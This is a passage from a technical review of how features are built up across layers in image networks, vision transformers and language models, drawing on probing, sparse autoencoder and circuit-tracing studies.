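They checked this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 photographs. In three of the four stages, the blocks' outputs were on average close to the stage's final values, and the spread around those values shrank from block to block. They also reproduce an example from another study, in which the nine image patches that most activated a filter were at first three light sources and six shiny highlights. Two blocks later, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter had become more selective for much the same thing.

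This seems the better explanation for image networks, because it accounts for both the deletion results and the curve detectors in ResNetV2-50. It still holds that features are built in order, but by stage instead of by layer. This is harder to check in transformers, because the residual stream has the same width in every layer, so nothing in the design marks the boundaries between any levels a language model might have.

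A layer's depth also doesn't reliably indicate how many steps went into computing a feature, since a sublayer near the top could read the embedding directly and compute something simple. Csordás and colleagues cite evidence that language models, too, tolerate the removal of most single layers, and their own measurements suggest that later layers mainly refine the prediction.

### Reaching across the text in one step

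In a convolutional network, small patterns have to come first. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of the receptive field after $n$ layers as

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{n}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions by which the filters of layer $i$ move at each step. For 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, this comes to $1+2n$. Ten such layers cover 21 pixels, and it would take 112 to cover an image 224 pixels wide. Real networks get there faster by taking bigger steps. If the filters in the first layer move two pixels at a time, every later layer adds four pixels instead of two.

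Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels that noticeably influence a neuron occupy only a fraction of its receptive field, so the constraint is tighter than the formula suggests. The influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape.

Attention has no such limit. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes

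$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the normalised stream at token $j$. The query $q_i=W_Qx_i$ and the key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers, and their dot product scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. Even in the first layer, the sums run over the current token and every earlier one. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied take in up to 2,048 tokens. A convolution that spans the current token and the two before it would need 1,024 layers to cover that distance.

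A language model doesn't have to begin with neighbouring words, and a single attention layer can make connections that look quite sophisticated. Elhage and colleagues trained models with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, and found that they consist of associations between neighbouring tokens and rules in which an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. For example, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

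If a single head in one of these models raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token, "in" or "at", affects how strongly the head attends to "keep". What the head then adds depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind. To avoid them, the model would have to combine "keep" with the preposition first or use a separate head for each phrase.

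Attention lets a feature combine two distant words in an early layer, but a feature that needs an intermediate result must still come after that result. An orderly progression from simple to complex features is therefore less certain in a language model than in a convolutional network. Finding one would also be more informative, because the architecture would not have produced it automatically.

### Connections that depend on the text

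Attention is a more serious problem for the composition claim. In a convolutional network, the weight from one position to another is fixed, so the left column of the edge filter described earlier has a weight of −1 in every photograph. In a transformer, the strength of the connection between two tokens also depends on the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which the model computes from the text.

Suppose an attention head can attend to two earlier tokens, and their scores are 2 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. In another text the scores are 0 and 2, so the shares reverse. The connection from the first token is now about seven times weaker, although no weight in the model has changed. Someone who looked only at the weights could not tell which tokens contribute to a feature in a given text.

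However, a head uses one pair of matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to determine where it attends, and another pair, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to determine what it copies from there. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model once, record all the shares $A_{ij}$, and run it again with those shares fixed. If the model has no MLP blocks and we ignore normalisation, every token then contributes to the prediction through a weighted sum. The sum over paths, which is only approximate in other residual networks, becomes exact. We can therefore write such a model's prediction for a particular text as a readable calculation, but a general account must also explain what determines where the heads attend.

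An earlier attention head can change a later head's query, its key, or the information it copies. Changing the copied information resembles composition in an image network, because it chains one movement of information to another. For example, if an earlier head copies the subject of each clause to the other words in that clause, a later head that attends to the previous clause can fetch that clause's subject. Changes to the query or key have no real counterpart in InceptionV1, where an earlier feature cannot change which positions a later neuron takes input from. Induction heads, which continue repeated passages of text, depend on a change to the key.

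*Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) treats attention as a convolution whose weights vary with the input. A head that always attends to the same relative position acts as one position in a convolutional filter. Nine such heads can reproduce a 3-by-3 filter, a result that *Transformed CNNs* (2021) takes from Cordonnier and colleagues. Language models learn some heads of this type, including ones that attend to the previous token.

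Suppose such a head copies information about the previous token to the current one. A neuron in the next MLP block gets 1 if the current token is "York", 1 if the copied information indicates "New", and a constant of −1.5. Both together give 0.5, while either alone gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron combines words the way the corner detector combines edges. If the head looked for the previous verb instead, we could still read how the neuron combines its inputs, but the copied information would come from a token selected by its grammatical role rather than from a fixed distance.

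In practice the recipes are far larger. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of what a single head copies has 2.5 billion entries, even in a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues think they understand these models only in the way someone can understand a large database. They also left out the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Researchers can explain parts of a language model from its weights, but this early work does not show that they can explain most of it that way.

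### Words instead of pixels

A language model also starts with more meaningful input than an image model does. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) notes that people produce language and pack it with meaning, while neighbouring areas of an image largely repeat each other. A model can easily fill in a missing patch of sky from the sky around it, without knowing what the picture shows. Models that learn by filling in gaps therefore benefit when more of the input is hidden in images than in text, as *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) notes in a review of such methods.

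A transformer with no layers turns the current token into its embedding and the embedding straight into scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can still learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A single pixel, by contrast, isn't enough to identify an object. Language models may have no equivalent of edges and curves, because they receive many of their basic units ready-made as tokens.

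However, tokens don't always match whole words or single meanings. Tokenizers often encode a name such as "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark, so the model has to combine the fragments to recognise the name. Whole words are often ambiguous too. "Bank" starts with the same embedding in an article about rivers as in one about loans, and the model can only tell which meaning applies from the surrounding words. The information already in tokens is therefore a reason to expect the hierarchy to start at a higher level than in image models, but only a weak reason to doubt that a hierarchy exists.

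Text also lacks an obvious counterpart of rotating an image. InceptionV1 has families of curve detectors with rotated copies of the same weights because a curve turned by 36 degrees is still a curve, but reversing a sentence usually destroys it. Shifting a phrase along the text is a partial counterpart of moving a shape across a picture, since transformers share weights across positions, much as convolutional networks do. Text also has related pairs, such as singular and plural or male and female words, and some attention heads raise the probability of one group while lowering that of the other. These pairs are more like left-facing and right-facing dog heads than like curves, which can have any orientation.

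Text can't be rotated like an image, which affects research more than it affects the claims themselves. Researchers have fewer tests like the rotated curves for language models, and they may have to work out many circuits one at a time.

Image and language models also differ in their last layers. InceptionV1 ends by choosing among 1,000 categories, so its last layers can discard details such as a dog's pose or the background colour. A language model has to predict a particular token. If the next word is "Ralph", the correct token in the middle of a sentence is the whole name with a leading space, but straight after a quotation mark it is the fragment "R". The model has to turn the same idea into different outputs. One would therefore expect features to become more abstract up to some depth and then more concrete again. That would contradict the simplest form of the order claim, but not the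 composition claim.

This last difference comes more from the task than from language. The image model in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* has to fill in missing patches, so it too must turn abstract features back into details. A separate part, the decoder, does this, and its design strongly affected how abstract the features before it were. A typical language model has no separate decoder, so a single stack of layers has to both build abstract features and turn them back into details.

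## Image transformers as a test of architecture against data

InceptionV1 and a language model differ in both architecture and data, so either could explain a difference between their features. An image transformer, usually called a vision transformer, is trained on photographs, like InceptionV1, but has nearly the same architecture as a language model. If its features still progress from edges to curves to objects across layers, convolution can't be the reason. If they don't, attention and the residual stream are enough to prevent that progression, even in a model trained on photographs.

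Image transformers differ from most language models in more than their data. An image patch can attend to every other patch, while a token in most language models can attend only to earlier ones. Most of these image models also learn to classify pictures or match them to captions, so their last layers don't have to turn ideas back into particular tokens.

### Cutting a picture into tokens

A typical model cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds another vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting 196 vectors serve as token embeddings. Most models also add a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final vector goes to the classifier.

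The learned matrix works like a set of convolutional filters that move 16 pixels at a time instead of sliding across the picture. It can respond to an edge inside a patch straight away, but the grid affects which shapes early features can detect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners only if they line up with the grid, and misses them when they are split across several patches. InceptionV1 doesn't have this problem because its filters overlap.

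### Local patterns without local wiring

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared vision transformers with convolutional ResNets. For each layer, they made a table of how similar every pair of images was in that layer's activations. They then compared the tables of two layers:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L'^2_{ij}}}$$

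Here $K'_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in one layer, and $L'_{ij}$ is their similarity in the other, both adjusted for averages. The score is 1 if the two layers group the images the same way.

By this measure, the ResNets had distinct stages, with early layers quite unlike late ones, while the vision transformers' layers were much more alike throughout. The lower half of a ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer.

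Much of this uniformity comes from early features that stay in the residual stream, so it is weaker evidence against the order claim than it seems. Skip connections carry the residual stream past each sublayer. When Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers without them in one block, the layers before that block hardly resembled the layers after it. Two layers can therefore look alike even if the later one has added something new.

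For each attention head, Raghu and colleagues averaged the distance between a patch and the places it attended to, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended across the whole image. These models were trained on JFT-300M, a very large collection of photographs. When the larger models were trained only on ImageNet, their early heads did not become local, and their accuracy was much lower.

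A vision transformer has to learn the local processing that convolution imposes, and it does so when trained on enough pictures. This is fairly good evidence that the structure of photographs makes it useful to start with small patterns. The lower accuracy with less data is weaker evidence, because a shortage of data could hurt a large model in other ways too. The architecture also favors local processing, since the residual stream at each position starts with that position's own patch and continues to depend on it strongly.

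Raghu and colleagues also grouped the first layer's heads by how far they attended. The more local the group, the more its output resembled the early layers of a ResNet, while the global heads computed something that those layers don't.

### Which features appear at which depth

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, optimised images to activate individual features in 38 models. They found edges and textures in the early layers, then parts, then whole objects. The method worked for neurons inside the MLP blocks but mostly failed for the queries, keys and values of attention. They suspect this is because attention must fit many concepts into 768 numbers in the model they studied most, while each MLP block has 3,072 neurons.

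Optimised images can mislead, as the tests on InceptionV1 showed. But Ghiasi and colleagues also found the photographs that activated each feature most, and mapped where in each photograph the activation occurred. One feature in layer 5 responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard. Until the last layer, even deep features activated at the place in the photograph that contained what they responded to, although the architecture does not require this.

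The late features also depended on what the model had to learn. CLIP, which learns to match pictures to captions, had one feature that responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another that responded to many things related to music. Ghiasi and colleagues did not find such broad categories in transformers trained only to classify. Changing the training can therefore change the late features even when the architecture stays the same.

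The most thorough evidence on how features change with depth comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The researchers labelled 200 sparse-autoencoder features in every layer of three models, about 6,600 in all. The models were CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels) and an ordinary classifier. In all three, colours and lines were common in the early layers and objects in the later ones. A feature in layer 5 of the classifier, for example, responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Features were hardest to interpret in the middle layers, where some seemed to represent things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

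*VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in a larger, 24-layer version of CLIP, from colours and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes. So edges, curves and textures generally come before object parts. This is a trend rather than a strict sequence, because the labels are people's judgements and the categories overlap.

Some features come from the architecture rather than the data. The labelled models contain position detectors, which respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the picture shows. Language models have similar features. Both kinds of transformer receive position as part of the input, so the similarity doesn't come from the content of photographs or text.

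The layer where a feature appears can also change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained separate sparse autoencoders for each layer at many points in the training of a small vision transformer. Most features that moved went to earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was greatest. The deeper layers also settled first. This doesn't fit the idea that the network finishes its edge detectors and then builds upwards from them.

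Järve and colleagues examined only the class token, which may not show where features first form. Ghiasi and colleagues kept one model's class token apart from the patches until the last layer, and the model still classified 78.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. Most of the visual processing in that model evidently happened in the patches.

### How far anyone has traced the circuits

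The residual replacement study traced one feature in a vision transformer that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector in the next layer, and both lines and simpler curves feed the final detector. This is essentially the same sequence as in InceptionV1, and it is the best evidence that the composition claim also holds in transformers.

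This trace is much less complete than the one in InceptionV1. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches, which removes information about position. In InceptionV1, the most convincing evidence was that the weights formed an arc, with each line detector in its proper place. The method also estimates how much one feature influences another, but does not show what the attention and MLP blocks each do. And the test with drawn curves used curves small enough to fit in one patch, while the full detectors in InceptionV1 respond to much larger ones.

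The same method gives plausible accounts of how the model recognizes objects. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features represented green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes by layer 6 and round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. For a freight car, the model combined features for a container, wheels and graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. Disabling the graffiti feature made the model better at telling real freight cars from pictures that contained only graffiti, and hardly changed its overall accuracy.

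These tests show that the features affect the answers, but the links between features are less certain. Disabling features in the traced circuits reduced the activity of later features by 55% on average, compared with 36% in randomly chosen circuits.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP. These transcoders reproduce the output of each MLP block from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones, and they usually captured 89% to 95% of the variance. The researchers then tested whether CLIP could still classify pictures with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. The table gives results for the version with 32-pixel patches on a set of 100 ImageNet categories.

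| MLP blocks replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.9% |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 68.9% |

The replacement therefore works least well for the early processing of patches, which is where edges and curves should form.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's features contributed to the output of every later MLP block. Each block's output came mostly from features in its own layer for patches, but from many layers for the class token. The result for patches is still compatible with features being built step by step, because each layer reads a stream that earlier layers have already written to. Features from the very first layer also contributed noticeably at every depth, perhaps because edges and textures remain in use. The study measured the contributions of whole layers and left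 attention and the tracing of individual concepts to future work.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did include attention in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They treated each attention head and MLP block as one unit and looked for the connections needed to recognise a category. For each photograph, they made a copy with the object erased and the gap filled in. They fed signals from the copy through one connection after another and discarded those where this made little difference. In an ordinary vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the chosen category.

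But repeated searches for the same category found different circuits. Their overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct connections across both circuits, was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 80/120 = 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly redundant ways to do the same job. If so, there may be no single circuit to find for a category. The connections they found also show only where information travels, not what it means.

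The number of features is another obstacle. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders with 589,824 features across the 12 layers of CLIP. About 5% of them, or nearly 30,000, are active for any one picture, so researchers have to concentrate on the strongest and hope that the rest matter little.

Nobody appears to have traced a circuit in an image transformer as fully as the curve circuit in InceptionV1. Doing so would mean explaining where each input has to be, how attention brings the inputs together and what the MLP neurons then compute. The natural final test would be to write the circuit's weights by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the curve circuit.

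### The four claims without convolution

The claim about meaning holds up well if researchers look for features in the right places, and it also covers properties that vary continuously. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found manifolds for lighting and shadow, properties that apply to a scene regardless of the objects in it.

Vision transformers also support the claim that simple features come before complex ones, and they are stronger evidence for it than InceptionV1. InceptionV1 had to detect small patterns first because its early layers could only combine nearby pixels. A vision transformer can combine opposite corners of an image in its first layer, yet it still mostly starts with colours and lines. Attention and a residual stream are therefore not enough to remove the hierarchy. If language models lack one, the more likely causes are text and the task of predicting it.

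Image transformers only partly confirm the findings on composition. Contrast, lines and curves appear in the same sequence, but no one has published an equivalent of the readable arrangement of weights that made the original findings so convincing. Universality holds best for simple visual features such as lines and curves, and less well for late features, which vary with the training task. Two networks can also share features because of their design, as with position detectors.

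### Image patches inside a language model

Some models combine an image transformer with a language model. The image transformer processes the picture, and a small network called a projection converts each patch's final vector into an input for the language model. These converted patches might resemble word embeddings, since those are the language model's usual inputs.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LATENTLENS* that projected image patches resemble word vectors from further into the language model. They built nine models by pairing each of three image transformers with each of three language models, training only the projection between them. They then ran about three million captions through each language model and stored each word's vector in context at eight layers. To interpret a patch, they looked for the stored vectors most similar to it. A patch of a tall building, for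 example, matched the word "stories" in a caption about a many-storied building.

GPT-5 judged whether the closest matches fitted the patch, and it largely agreed with human judges in a check of 1,020 cases. Across these nine models and six existing ones, 68% of patches had a fitting match, compared with 32% when the patches were compared with plain token embeddings.

The closest matches usually came from the middle layers, even for patches that had just entered the language model. In one pairing, most matches for patches at the input came from layer 8. In another, layer 16 gave the closest matches at every depth. These layer numbers are approximate because Krojer and colleagues stored only eight layers, but they saw the same jump to the middle layers in all six existing models.

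This suggests that a language model's early layers mainly serve text. Tokens can be fragmentary or ambiguous until the model takes in their context. A patch needs less of this work because a whole image transformer has already processed it, and the patch vectors changed very little as they passed through the language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports, as a preliminary finding, that visual features persist through the early layers. If so, the early layers do for tokens roughly what edge detectors do for pixels, and patches can largely do without that stage.

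However, Krojer and colleagues measured similarity and did not test how the matched meanings affect the model's answers. In November 2026 they also reported that, in three of the existing models, a few stored vectors were the closest match for most patches regardless of the picture. Correcting for this raised the share of interpretable patches, but such vectors could also distort which layer appears closest. A more direct test would be to let image patches skip the early layers and see whether the answers get worse.

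## Which features language models hold at which depth

Testing the order claim on language models requires an independent measure of complexity, which older language software provides. Before neural networks took over, programs processed text in a pipeline. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and another worked out the grammar. Later ones worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Each step used the results of earlier steps, so the pipeline roughly ranks properties of language from simple to complex.

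### The classical pipeline in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for these steps in BERT, a transformer trained largely to fill in missing words. They used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. The model's weights stay fixed, so a probe can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

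For each of eight tasks, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. One received only the token embeddings, the next also received layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement in the score when the probe gains access to layer $l$, the expected layer for a task is

$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}$$

Suppose the score rises by 6 points with layer 1, by 3 with layer 2 and by 1 with layer 8. The expected layer is then (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 2.

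In a 24-layer BERT, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). A 12-layer version had the same general order, with each kind of information at about the same relative depth. Information about grammar was mostly concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over much of the network.

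The order holds only on average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked". The model resolved a supposedly later step first and apparently used it to correct an earlier one, which a strict pipeline could not do.

The exact depth also depended on the method. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, perhaps because shallow clues are enough for many examples. But when Tenney and colleagues trained a probe to weight the layers, most of the weight went to layers 9 to 20. Both methods put the tasks in a similar order, so that order is more trustworthy than any particular layer number.

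### Long examples and late layers

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these findings but disputed their interpretation. They pointed out that tasks differ in how much text an example spans. A name may be two words long, while a pronoun can be far from the phrase it refers to. When they included longer examples, the expected layer rose, most clearly for four of the seven tasks they studied. A task might therefore appear to depend on later layers because its examples are long, even if the property is no more abstract.

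Suppose a model resolves grammatical links at layer 3 in short examples and layer 6 in long ones, and names at layer 4 in short examples and layer 7 in long ones. Links come first at either length. But if all the test examples of links are long and all those of names are short, the averages are 6 for links and 4 for names, so names appear to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues found this kind of reversal for the same two tasks in BERT. Links had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but a suitable choice of examples gave links the higher expected layer overall.

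Varying the mix of lengths for every task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, which makes it very hard to read a precise sequence from the original result. But seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and no mix of lengths could produce about 96% of them, so some of the order holds regardless of length.

Features in later layers can look more abstract when they only span more text. The same confusion can arise in image networks, where receptive fields grow with depth. BERT can connect distant words in any layer, yet it still tends to resolve longer examples in later layers. A fair test of whether more abstract features come later has to compare properties that differ in abstraction but span the same amount of text.

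In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the earlier probing studies and concluded that a pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe also accounted for token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. They found stronger regularities than those linked to depth, so they think layers alone cannot explain how BERT's structure reflects linguistic categories. There is still fair evidence for a loose trend in BERT from local grammar to wider meaning, but little for a strict sequence of steps.

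### From word pieces to ideas and back

The tasks given to BERT came from linguistics, so they could not reveal a feature that linguists hadn't named. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, instead looked at what individual neurons responded to in models with up to 64 layers. Neurons in the MLP blocks of ordinary transformers are often polysemantic, so they trained models with a different activation function:

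$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of a block's activations, and the function multiplies each by its own softmax share. Large activations suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. So a feature that uses a single neuron keeps its strength, while one spread evenly over many neurons becomes much weaker.

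People then spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the 64-layer model, from 33% to 42%. The neurons they could explain had different roles at different depths.

| Depth | Typical role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
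| Early | Turns tokens into words or distinguishes uses of the same token | "ing" after "Trend"; "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, with a neuron for each; "<" in Python or in HTML |
| Middle | Represents a more abstract idea | A number that counts people; a clause that describes music |
| Late | Turns words back into tokens | After "st", makes "rag" more likely, as part of "stragglers" |

Elhage and colleagues call the early role de-tokenization and the late one re-tokenization. They describe the whole picture as "very preliminary", and the limits of their method justify that caution. The judges saw only text on which a neuron fired strongly, so they could have missed other things that activated it weakly. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this way of assessing neurons. They also suspect that the new activation function hides some features, because it suppresses small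 activations that the normalisation step after it can restore. Their account therefore covers only some of the features, the ones that were easiest to find.

Still, the late neurons fit the expectation that features in a language model become more abstract and then more concrete again, unlike those in an image classifier. A word fragment like "rag" is as concrete as anything in the model's input.

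In image models, complexity and abstraction mostly increase together with depth, but in language models they need to be considered separately. A neuron that promotes "rag" after "st" has a concrete effect. But if it does so only when "stragglers" fits the earlier text, its activation depends on an elaborate computation. Such a neuron in a late layer contradicts the idea that abstraction keeps increasing, but not the idea that later features need more computation.

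### Four stages and two damaging tests

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar account with four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The last two stages divide the conversion into tokens between neurons that raise the probability of likely tokens and neurons that eliminate unlikely ones. The evidence comes from five families of models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it covers a wider range of ordinary transformers than the work on modified neurons.

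Researchers began by altering the layers of eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next, or swapped two adjacent layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, and swapping did less than deletion. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, leaving predictions spread over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, though not in GPT-2.

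As with the residual image networks, this result fits better with levels that each span several layers than with a new level in every layer. Lad and colleagues also found blocks of adjacent layers with similar activations, which suggests the same thing. But they swapped only adjacent layers, so their test counts against a strict layer-by-layer order but not against a broader one. A model might still fail if layer 25 ran before layer 5.

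The researchers used several other measurements to learn what the stages do. In the early layers, attention went mostly to nearby tokens, and it became less local with depth. Some attention heads helped to assemble words split into several tokens, such as "refurbishments". In one Pythia model, a head in layer 2 carries information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one.

Researchers tested whether a probe could tell if a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

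They then checked how far the model had progressed towards a prediction at each depth. The logit lens is a method that applies a model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through, as if no layers remained. This gives a probability $p_i$ for each token, and the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

measures how uncertain the prediction is. If 1,024 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, and if only two are, it is 1 bit. In the models, it stayed high until about the middle and then declined. The meaning of a word was therefore easiest to read before the prediction had narrowed to a few tokens.

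The logit lens may exaggerate this because it assumes that early layers represent tokens in the same directions as the last layer. Features can change direction between layers, so an early prediction could look vague because the output matrix doesn't fit the stream at that depth. The neurons give more direct evidence. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the output matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Across 16 models, neurons that strongly promote a few tokens began to appear around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through. Near the end, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumbered them.

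Lad and colleagues also repeated each layer in blocks of five. When the block was in the later half of the model, the final prediction became more certain, as expected if those layers sharpen it. Together, these results make the rise and fall of abstraction fairly convincing as an average pattern. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can contain several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

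### From an apple to an analogy

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the order claim more directly by giving Llama-3.2-3b, a 28-layer model, short phrases of increasing complexity. Bogdan trained classifiers on each layer's activations and noted the layer at which they predicted a property best.

| Property | Example of a text | Layers with the best predictions |
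|---|---|---|
| A feature of one object, such as being edible | "An apple" | 2–7 |
| A relation between two things | "A church and organ" | 8–12 |
| Whether a four-part analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

The tests of single objects used 300 objects and 20 features that people had listed for them. The relations included whether an object belongs in a scene and whether an animal would eat a food. For food, Bogdan trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. The classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that meat goes with "yes", because that answer was wrong for the other group.

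The features of single objects became harder to predict after their peaks, then slightly easier in the last few layers. This final rise in predictability fits the idea that the model returns to concrete words just before its output. Predictability peaked after the input embeddings, even for a phrase as simple as "An apple". Bogdan suggests that the first layers may be joining the tokens of split words, or that the embeddings mainly serve grammar.

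The order from objects to relations is clear, but the evidence that analogies come even later is weak. Bogdan made invalid analogies in two ways. In the easy version, such as "a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree", one mismatched pair is enough to reveal the error. In the hard version, "a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", both pairs are related, and you have to compare them to see that one is reversed. Both versions peaked at similar layers when the classifier read the fourth item. When it read the second item, the easy version peaked slightly earlier, at about layer 10. The small delay may therefore come from reading further into the text rather than from the analogy itself.

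Another experiment strengthens this suspicion. Bogdan put about 100 words of unrelated text after the phrase and tried to predict the same properties from the last word. The predictions were still better than chance, but accuracy peaked in deeper layers. The filler didn't make the properties more abstract, so distance alone can move the peaks deeper, much as Slobodkin and colleagues found in BERT. Deep layers can evidently hold simple facts about distant text as well as abstract ideas.

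In the larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, probe accuracy on relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, dropped, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The two peaks appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies with this model, and in none with the smaller one. Bogdan suggests that abstraction may fluctuate with depth or that the model may have several hierarchies in parallel. The results do not show which explanation is right, but under either one, abstraction does not rise steadily with depth. Only one model of each size was tested, so it is unclear whether size causes the difference.

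### Following features from layer to layer

All of these probes test for properties that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds features without needing them specified, but autoencoders trained on different layers produce separate dictionaries of features, so researchers have to match features across dictionaries to find out whether one in layer 11 was already present in layer 10.

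One way to judge whether a feature is new at a given layer is to compare its direction with those of the features in the previous layer. Suppose layer 10 has features in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A feature at (0.99, 0.14, 0) in layer 11 is almost the same as the first, so the residual stream probably carried it forward. A feature at (0.7, 0.7, 0) is about equally similar to both and may combine them. A feature at (0, 0, 1) is similar to neither and may be new. These are only likely explanations, because similar directions don't show how the model computed a feature.

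*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier matching studies in which some features kept nearly identical directions over many consecutive layers, and evidence that several MLP blocks can build a feature jointly. A count of the features in a layer can therefore include some carried over from earlier layers and others that are only partly built.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided having to match features between layers by training one autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. All layers share the same dictionary, so one can see directly at which layers each feature is active. Because the stream preserves information, the researchers expected features to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

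Over a sample of 10 million tokens, individual features were indeed active at many layers. For any one token, however, a feature was usually active at only one. It might appear in layer 3 for one word and in layer 9 for another. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues calculated how the activity of feature $j$ at token $t$ was distributed over the layers:

$$P(l\mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'}h_j(x_{t,l'})}$$

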